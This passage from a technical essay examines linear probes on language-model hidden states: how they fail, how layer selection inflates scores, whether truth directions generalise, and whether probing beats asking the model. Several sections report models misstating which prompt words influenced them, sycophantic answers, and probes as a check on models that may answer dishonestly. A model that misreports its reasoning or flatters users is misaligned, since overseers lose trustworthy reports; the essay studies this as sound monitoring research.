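| taxes | taxes | yes |

Suppose the hidden state is the sum of one vector for the passage's topic and another for the question's topic. A linear probe's score s then satisfies

s(taxes, taxes) = s(volcanoes, taxes) + s(taxes, volcanoes) − s(volcanoes, volcanoes)

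If the probe gets the first three rows right, with positive scores for "yes" and negative ones for "no", the score for the fourth must be negative, which is wrong. The same happens whichever row is left out. *Teaching Key Machine Learning Principles Using Anti-learning Datasets* (2020) found this effect with similar data, on which a simple classifier scored 0% when tested on one left-out example at a time. If the problem did come before the description in the Pythia experiment, this effect could have lowered the score.

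Finally, a cue that predicts one label in one dataset can predict the opposite label in another. Garg's text classifier, trained on "larger than" statements, got every "smaller than" statement wrong. Marks and Tegmark's probes scored 0.07 on this test with LLaMA-2-13B and 0.55 with the 70B model. We would therefore expect a probe that had learned only the wording to reverse its predictions, as the 13B probes did.

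In all these cases, a score far below chance indicates a systematic pattern. An AUC of 0.07 is as far from chance as 0.93, so it can't by itself show that the hidden states contain nothing.

### The best of many layers

Researchers often train a probe at every layer and report the best one. If the test data contain n₁ positive and n₀ negative examples, the AUC of a useless probe varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

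√[(n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁n₀)]

With 20 examples of each kind and no signal, a probe's AUC has a standard deviation of 0.09. If 32 layers gave independent results, the best AUC among them would average about 0.69 without any signal. Neighbouring layers usually give similar results, so the real inflation is smaller. However, *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) notes that cross-validation makes the AUC vary more than this, and it uses a standard deviation 1.4 times as large.

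Choosing the best layer by its score on the test data can inflate that score. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured this effect in models of brain recordings. Choosing the layer on separate validation data instead lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer that had seemed better than the output turned out to be worse.

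When there is too little data for a separate validation set, nested cross-validation can help. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) describes it as two loops, an inner one for making all the choices and an outer one for testing the result on data the inner loop never used. The method still gives inflated scores if copies of an example are on both sides of the outer split.

Another remedy is to measure how well the whole search does on meaningless labels. Vicidomini swapped "true" and "false" at random within each pair of statements, repeated the search over 29 layers and recorded the best AUC. After B repetitions, the p-value is

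p = (1 + number of repetitions that match or beat the real result) / (B + 1)

None of 200 repetitions matched the real result, which gives p = 1/201, or about 0.005. The test corrects for the choice of layer, but a probe that relied on a surface cue would also pass it.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe with enough capacity can learn a task from its training labels even if the model has learned little about it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a measure called selectivity to detect this. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that labelled each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word a random label, so that "dog" might count as a verb wherever it occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity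 is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| the same network with a 10-unit hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The neural network's tiny advantage on the real task could easily come from its greater ability to memorise. Selectivity also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

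*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that random labels can't be recovered from the hidden state itself. If the word is easy to identify from the state, a high score on the random control labels partly reflects the state, not just the probe's capacity.

A control task is most useful when it tests for the specific shortcut researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a chain of reasoning would correct a direct answer. Copying states from early positions worked more often, so a probe might have learned only the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes' AUCs were on average 0.26 to 0.28 higher than the control probes'.

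Ramos Fernandez's random noun labels were a control like Hewitt and Liang's. For relevance, one could shuffle the labels among the questions paired with each passage. A probe that only recognises passages would do about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

### What does a negative result rule out?

When a well-designed probe fails, it shows that this class of probe, with this amount of data, couldn't read the property at the chosen position and layer. The property may still be readable in some other way. The Pythia post acknowledges that relevance might be encoded at other positions or non-linearly.

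*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) shows that results depend on the type of probe and the token position. The researchers used a small neural network to find a signal for correctness that carried over between datasets, but they could not find it with a single linear direction. They also trained probes at a token added after each answer and tested them at the end of the answer without that token. These probes worked well in a small Gemma model but were close to guessing in a small Llama model. Results also depend on the layer. Poulis and colleagues could read the truth of counting statements only in late layers.

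A probe can also miss a signal if it has too little training data. In *Before the Choice* (2026), one positive control, a probe for something that the hidden state is known to contain, scored 0.39 with about 218 training examples, 0.62 with 421 and 0.75 with 852. With only the smallest set, the researchers might have concluded that the information was missing.

The control should also be about as difficult as the real task. The Pythia probe that distinguished text from random tokens had an AUC of 0.999 even at the first layer, so its success doesn't show that the setup could have detected a relation between two texts. A better control would be detecting whether the passage and the question share a particular word.

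### From templates to a model's own answers

A probe may work well on simple test sentences but poorly on the text that people want to check. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) re-examined SAPLMA, an earlier truth probe that uses a small neural network to read the hidden state at a statement's last token. They first repeated the original test, training the probe on five topics and testing it on a sixth. At layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, accuracy averaged 83%, as in the original study.

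Many of the false statements in that test were implausible because a program had filled in a random value, as in "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". Servedio and colleagues replaced them with false statements to which the model assigned about the same probability as the true ones. Accuracy at the same layer fell to 74% for probes trained on the old statements and 77% for probes trained on the new ones.

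For a more realistic test, Servedio and colleagues asked the model each trivia question ten times and kept the answers to questions it got right about half the time. GPT-4o mini marked the answers as right or wrong. The probes were now right only 56% to 59% of the time on average, depending on the layer. The researchers had trained these probes on the same kind of generated answers, to questions from other quiz websites, so the low accuracy isn't just a failure of transfer.

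The selection of questions makes the test especially hard, since a model that gives a right answer only half the time may have no stable information about which answer is right. The result therefore doesn't show that probes fail on answers the model gives consistently, and it comes from two older models. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about contradiction probes tested only on constructed sentences. Rathmayr and colleagues' probes did much better on real model errors, but those probes checked answers against a source in the prompt instead of against the model's memory.

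Sometimes only the threshold fails to transfer. On 245 statements written by the model OPT-6.7b, SAPLMA had an AUC of 0.77 at the last layer but an accuracy of only 64% with the usual threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold to about 0.89 increased accuracy to 73%.

### One truth direction or many?

Researchers disagree about why truth probes transfer poorly between tasks. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were right, using seven datasets that ranged from trivia to biology and mathematics. The probes transferred between similar trivia datasets but did badly on most other combinations. The cosine similarity between two probes' weights was usually below 0.5, and probes with more similar weights tended to transfer better (correlation 0.59).

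"Orthogonal" is a strong word for these results. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in this model would have a cosine of only about 0.02 in magnitude. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), probes for rhetorical questions partly transferred between two datasets even though the cosines between them were only about 0.2 to 0.4.

Azizian and colleagues also trained probes that used as few coordinates of the hidden state as possible, and found that probes for different tasks used mostly different coordinates. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because when several coordinates carry the same information, such a probe may keep any one of them.

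Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that a general truth direction can exist even when a probe trained on one kind of truth fails on another. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes transferred well between five kinds of truth, including facts about the world, logic and fiction, but had an AUC of only about 0.55 at detecting answers that the model had changed to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one.

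They also explain why the ordinary cosine can mislead. Their hidden states have 8,192 numbers but vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions, and a probe's weights in the other directions hardly affect its scores. They therefore weight the comparison by the covariance Σ of the test data, which records how much the states vary in each direction:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

For example, the probes a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8. If the first coordinate has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or 0.83. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is not very surprising, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and a probe whose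 scores agree with those of a nearly perfect one will also do well.

Success after joint training also doesn't prove that the tasks share a direction. If truth in one task varies only along (1, 0) and truth in another only along (0, 1), a probe trained on either task won't transfer to the other, but w = (1, 1) works perfectly for both. Similarly, Azizian and colleagues found that training on all seven datasets together worked about as well as adding up the weights of the separate probes.

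A stricter test is to leave one dataset out of the joint training, but the results conflict. Azizian and colleagues still found large drops on the omitted dataset. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), training on several datasets instead of one raised the average AUC on other datasets from 0.66 to 0.91 in Qwen2-7B but made almost no difference in GPT-2. The tasks may explain part of the conflict, since Azizian and colleagues included mathematical problems and judged the model's own answers.

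*The Confidence Manifold* also reports a transfer failure that looks like a reversed cue. Probes trained on one dataset, TruthfulQA, had AUCs of 0.18 to 0.47 on another, HaluEval, although new probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The directions learned from the two datasets were almost at right angles, which would normally give an AUC near 0.5. The score of 0.18 is far below that, which suggests that the first probe was responding to something that goes with wrong answers in HaluEval. A classifier trained on the text alone could show whether the 0.99 also comes from the wording.

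A model may not use a direction in its hidden states even if that direction predicts truth across many tasks. When Ying and colleagues pushed hidden states along directions specific to one kind of truth, the model became more confident in correct answers relative to wrong ones. Pushing them along the general direction made its performance slightly worse.

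## Is reading the internals better than asking the model?

Several of the probes in earlier sections did better than the models they read. Rathmayr and colleagues' probes, for example, detected unsupported answers much better than the same models did when asked directly. But the probes were trained on thousands of labelled answers, whereas the models were only given a question, so the gap does not prove that the models had information they failed to report.

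### Making the comparison fair

Suppose a prompt contains "Ann has never left Norway" and "Ann grew up in Peru". There are at least four ways to find out whether a model has registered the contradiction:

- A trained probe reads the hidden state at the end of the text.
- The prompt asks whether the statements conflict, and a researcher compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word.
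- The model writes a short answer.
- The model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

A short answer usually gives only the more probable word, without showing how probable it was. Written reasoning lets the model do more computation, because each token it writes becomes input for the next one. A probe at the end of the text can read only what the model has worked out in a single pass through its layers.

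The probe's main advantage is that it is trained on labelled examples, from which it learns how the annotators use each category and where to set the threshold. Suppose a model is asked whether two sentences contradict each other, and it gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 for every contradictory pair and 0.2 for every other pair. With a threshold of 0.5, it never reports a contradiction, though its output separates the two groups perfectly. A few labelled pairs would be enough to move the threshold to 0.3. Comparing AUCs removes the threshold advantage, but the probe has still learned the categories from examples.

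For a fair test, researchers should give the prompted model the same labelled data as the probe, either as worked examples or for fine-tuning. They should also choose the prompt's wording on data separate from the test data, as they do the probe's layer. To find out whether the hidden states add information beyond the model's output probabilities, they can train one classifier on those probabilities and another on the probabilities plus the hidden state, then compare the two.

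*Structured but Silent* (2026) takes some of these steps. It trains probes to classify requests by the capabilities they require, and compares them with text classifiers and with the model's own answers after four worked examples. On 220 requests with misleading wording, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B got all three parts of the classification right 60% of the time, compared with 36% to 39% for the text classifiers. The model still sees far fewer examples than a probe is normally trained on.

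### How much of the lead is calibration?

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined why probes disagreed with two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They used yes-or-no search questions (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and true or false claims (CREAK). These are the accuracies for GPT-J:

| | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer probabilities | 61.8 | 84.1 | 50.4 |
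| Probe on the last layer | 62.5 | 88.6 | 71.0 |
| Both combined | 62.7 | 90.5 | 71.3 |

The probes were also much better calibrated. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are right. GPT-J's own probabilities were poorly calibrated on BoolQ and CREAK, and Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' lead to this difference in calibration.

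They also fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs, which gave the model some training on the task. Its answers were then 6.9 points more accurate than the probe's on SciQ and 4.0 points more accurate on CREAK, while the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. So the probe's advantage in the original comparison came partly from training.

If models often "knew" the right answer and gave a wrong one, there should be many questions on which the probe is confidently right and the model confidently wrong. Such cases were rare on BoolQ and SciQ. They were more common on CREAK, but the probes also made many errors there. More often, one of the two was uncertain, or each did better on different questions. That is why a weighted average of their probabilities could beat both:

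p_combined = λ · p_probe + (1 − λ) · p_model

Liu and colleagues chose λ on 500 separate examples. The average beat the probe in four of six comparisons.

### Hidden knowledge

Calibration can't explain the results of Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, because they compare only answers to the same question. They measure knowledge of a fact as

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

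Rescaling the scores or moving a threshold doesn't change K, because the scores stay in the same order. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal states gives a higher average K than any score based on its output probabilities.

The study used 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model, used another model to grade them, and added the right answer if it was missing. The internal score came from a linear probe. The three output scores were the model's probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and its probability of responding "True" when asked whether the answer was correct.

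One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores, where the study counts both Volvo answers as right:

| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
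| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, though with a threshold of 0.5 it would reject every answer, including the right ones.

The probe had the highest average K for all three models and all four kinds of question, with an average relative gap of 40% over the best output score. The gap would be 40% if, for instance, the probe ranked 70% of pairs correctly and the best output score ranked 50% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral 7B and only 14% for Llama 3 8B. In a smaller test with 200 sampled answers per question, the gap was 12.5% for Qwen3-32B.

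The method of asking made a large difference. The probability of "True" was the best output score in every setting, and it explains why the gap was small in Llama. Asking a model to check its answer can therefore reveal some of the information that seems hidden when it writes the answer.

On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts. This is more surprising if there were many different wrong answers, since a random score would put the right answer first one time in 11 with ten wrong answers, but one time in 101 with a hundred.

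Gekhman and colleagues kept the people and things in the training questions out of the test questions, so the probe couldn't have just memorised the facts. But it learned from labelled answers to the same four kinds of question, while none of the output scores used labels. Their definition requires the probe to beat every possible output score, and the study tried three. A classifier trained on all three output scores with the same labels would be a stricter comparison. It would also be useful to score the same answers after changing the question's subject, to see whether the probe just gives certain kinds of answers higher scores whatever the subject.

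The practical gain was modest. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest out of 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, compared with 22.3% for choosing the most probable sample. Perfect selection from the same samples would have reached 44.3%.

### A correctness direction and its baseline

On multiple-choice questions, the comparison also depends on how researchers read the model's own answer. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took fifty questions and, for each, subtracted the average hidden state after the wrong answers from the hidden state after the right one. They averaged these differences to get a correctness direction. To answer a new question, they ran the model once for each option and chose the option whose hidden state had the largest dot product with that direction.

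Armstrong and colleagues reported large accuracy gains over the models' own probabilities in five models. On the four-choice science questions of ARC-Challenge, accuracy rose from 48% to 80% for Qwen-2.5-7B and from about 46% to 59% for Llama 3.1 8B. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, Llama's accuracy rose from 28.7% to 80.4%. They suggested that models contain a correctness signal that their output doesn't reflect.

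The size of such gains can depend on how researchers score the model's own answers. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes two common ways to score multiple-choice questions. In cloze scoring, researchers add each option to the question separately and measure the probability of its words. In lettered scoring, the prompt lists all the options as A, B, C and D, and the model's answer is the most probable letter.

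Armstrong and colleagues used cloze scoring as their baseline, which can underestimate what a model has learned. Suppose the right answer to a question about photosynthesis is "carbon dioxide". A model that has learned this may divide its probability among "carbon dioxide", "CO2" and "the gas carbon dioxide", so a wrong option with only one common wording can score higher. Lettered scoring avoids this problem because the model only has to choose a letter. But the order of the options can then affect the answer, so *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* also scores them in reverse order.

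The direction and cloze scoring both scored each option separately. A gain over cloze scoring therefore doesn't show that the hidden states contain more than the model's answer would reveal if the prompt listed all the options. A probe could test that by reading the hidden state at the end of the lettered prompt, just before the model outputs a letter. On TruthfulQA, the direction may reflect how the true answers are worded, since its fifty examples came from the same dataset. A classifier trained only on the text would test this.

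The direction brought no gain when the model wrote its own answers. The model generated five answers to each of a set of trivia questions, and using the direction to choose among them gave an accuracy of 35.3%. The model's default answer scored 36.0%, and a perfect choice would have scored 46.7%. The paper also reports that the right answer beat all three wrong ones on 69.3% of the ARC questions for Qwen-2.5-1.5B. That figure can't be right, because the method's accuracy, which measures the same thing, was 61.1%. The 69.3% appears to be the AUC of 0.693, mislabeled.

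### What the hidden states add to the output

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured how much hidden states improve a detector that already uses output signals. On multiple-choice questions, adding them raised the AUC by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. On a recall task, the AUC rose by only 0.002 and 0.004, partly because the detector was already close to perfect with output signals alone.

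Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for the model's confidence in its output removed an average of 60.3% of the probe signal across 14 models. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states were at most about three points better than simple features of the prompt, such as the category of question, at predicting whether answers were correct. The paper points out that a model must represent its decision to refuse a question, but needn't represent whether its answer is correct.

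A contradiction between two statements in a prompt is a different case, since the model has both statements and doesn't need further facts about the world to compare them. It may still lack the necessary background knowledge or have too few steps to make the comparison.

Other evidence favors reading the internals. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) trained a linear model on hidden states with a few dozen labels. Its estimates of economic statistics were often better than the language model's written answers, especially for less common statistics. This also held for a language model that reasons at length before answering. Labels don't fully explain the result, because training on other statistics also gave better estimates than the written answers for statistics whose labels weren't used.

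### Asking directly about contradictions

In *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves*, Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman (2024) asked two versions of ChatGPT to explain how two claims were related and then rate their consistency from 0 to 10. They repeated each question 100 times. For "The theory of evolution has been conclusively demonstrated" and "The earth is flat", version 3.5's ratings clustered at two separate values. In one reply, the explanation for a rating of 0 was that science supports the first claim and rejects the second, so they contradict each other. This confuses consistency with truth, since evolution could have happened on a flat earth. Version 4 made no such obvious errors.

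Huntsman and colleagues also tested three claims: the earth is flat, the earth has a blue sky, and flat planets have red skies. Any two of these can be true together, but all three can't (unless a sky can be both colours). The models sometimes rated the pair of first and third claims below 10, which the researchers took as a sign of the inconsistency among all three. However, that pair is consistent, so the low rating is a mistake, even though it helped reveal a real inconsistency. Correct ratings for every pair would not have revealed it. The obvious remedy is to ask about all three claims at once.

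Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, gave models larger sets of statements that contradicted each other about where objects lay on an imaginary map. They asked the models where one object lay relative to another, and allowed them to reply that the description was inconsistent. GPT-4o reported the inconsistency in 15% of 380 cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 58%, o1-mini in 91% and o4-mini in 98.95%.

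Much of this difference probably comes from how well each model can work through the positions. On a consistent map described as a chain of relations, GPT-4o got about 72% of the relations wrong and o4-mini at most 3%. A model that can't follow the chain is unlikely to detect a contradiction in it.

The 98.95% should be read with some caution because every description in the test was contradictory. A model that always replied "inconsistent" would have scored 100%, and Bae's circular statements show that models can often give that answer wrongly. The cases may also have been less varied than their number suggests. The 20 objects on the synthetic map form exactly 380 ordered pairs, so all the questions may concern a single description.

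In *ConflictScore* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini recognised 90% of the cases with conflicting evidence and 96% of those without, across five datasets. This is a good result for a small model with no probe.

Finding a contradiction is harder for a model when it is doing another task. *Solving versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) added contradictions to tax cases. In one, Alice and Bob file their taxes jointly and, a sentence later, separately. The prompt told the models to return no figure if the facts didn't determine one. Four models that solved ordinary cases well, including GPT-5 mini and Kimi K2.5, declined to answer at most 15% of the contradictory cases and returned the original case's answer without warning in 63% to 76%.

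The same four models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions when given a separate prompt to check whether the facts were sufficient and consistent. Sadowski and Chudziak then discarded the tax calculation whenever this check flagged a contradiction. Across all six models they tested, the combined system declined to answer 70% to 83% of the contradictory cases, and its accuracy on ordinary cases fell by at most 5.1 points.

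One extra question was enough to get the models to point out most of the contradictions. If someone had instead trained a probe on the runs in which the models calculated the tax, and found that it detected contradictions, the result would have looked like hidden knowledge.

Length is another obstacle. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 was given full scientific papers and found only one of the 13 contradictions that a human reader had identified, though it also found five that the reader had missed. It recognised 12 of the 13 when the prompt contained just the relevant passages. Selecting those passages is much of the task, however, so attention-based ranking or another search method would have to do it before such a check could run automatically.

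### Influence that the model denies

People can also ask a model which parts of its prompt are relevant. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, compared such answers with measurements. As a model reasoned through a problem, they deleted one earlier word at a time and recorded whether the most probable next word changed. They then asked the model whether each deletion would change the next word.

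The two Qwen 3.5 models wrongly answered "no" in 31.3% to 79.7% of these cases, depending on the model and dataset, and two Gemma 3 models did so in 10.7% to 46.4%. When influence was measured instead by each prompt word's effect on the whole response, the models wrongly answered "no" for 9.1% to 68.0% of the substantial influences.

Many of these influences have little to do with relevance. In one example, deleting "and" lowered the probability of "complete" from 14.4% to 8.5%, so "significant", at 12.1%, became the most probable next word, even though "and" gave no evidence about the question. Human annotators reviewed 150 words that one Qwen model had labelled irrelevant and agreed that 87% were superfluous to the reasoning. The model's labels were therefore often correct about relevance in the ordinary sense, but wrong about which words affected its next word.

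The wording of the questions also affects the answers. The question about single words requires predicting what the model would write, which is hard to do by reading the text. The question about whole responses states that common function words are almost always filler, which encourages the model to deny their influence. A model that always answered "no" would also have a denial rate of 100%, so denial rates should be compared with the model's answers about words whose deletion changed nothing.

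The model's verdicts were nevertheless useful. Jiang and colleagues removed the direct contribution of one prompt word by setting its keys and values to zero, then let the model answer again. On the maths problems in GSM8K, this gave the following accuracies for Qwen-3.5-4B:

| Word removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 72.3% |
| the most influential word | 44.2% |
| the most influential word that the model called necessary | 71.7% |
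| the most influential word that the model called unnecessary | 81.2% |

The most influential word was often a number that the problem needed. Measuring influence alone couldn't distinguish such a number from a distracting word, but asking the model could. The gain was smaller elsewhere, averaging 1.1 to 3.9 points across five datasets for the four models. Attention wasn't a good substitute because, although the influential words received 1.7 to 4.1 times the average attention, removing the most-attended tokens lowered average accuracy in every model.

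### Cost, access and reliability

Once a model has read a text, a linear probe needs only one dot product. Asking the model a separate question takes another run, and written reasoning may take thousands more tokens. This makes probes attractive for screening large amounts of text, with a slower check for suspicious cases. But probes need labelled examples, and they often transfer poorly, so a new kind of text may require new labels.

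Probes also need access to hidden states, which companies usually don't provide for their strongest models. To find contradictions within a text, one can have an open model read the text and probe that model instead, as O'Neill and colleagues did. But this observer can't recover a fact that a closed model has stored but not written, and it may be much weaker than the closed model, which one could ask directly.

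A probe can be as sensitive to the prompt as a written answer is. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), shortening the prompt lowered a probe's recall by 23.7 percentage points on the same model. With written reasoning, a reader can at least check the two statements it cites, even if the reasoning is an unreliable account of what influenced the model.

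The case for reading the internals is strongest when the model may not answer honestly. Feng and colleagues' probes still recovered the facts in a text when the prompt told the model to give the opposite answer, and a better question might not have helped in that situation. For ordinary documents, asking a capable model directly about consistency is the better starting point. A probe is worth adding if, on new examples, it catches errors that the question misses.
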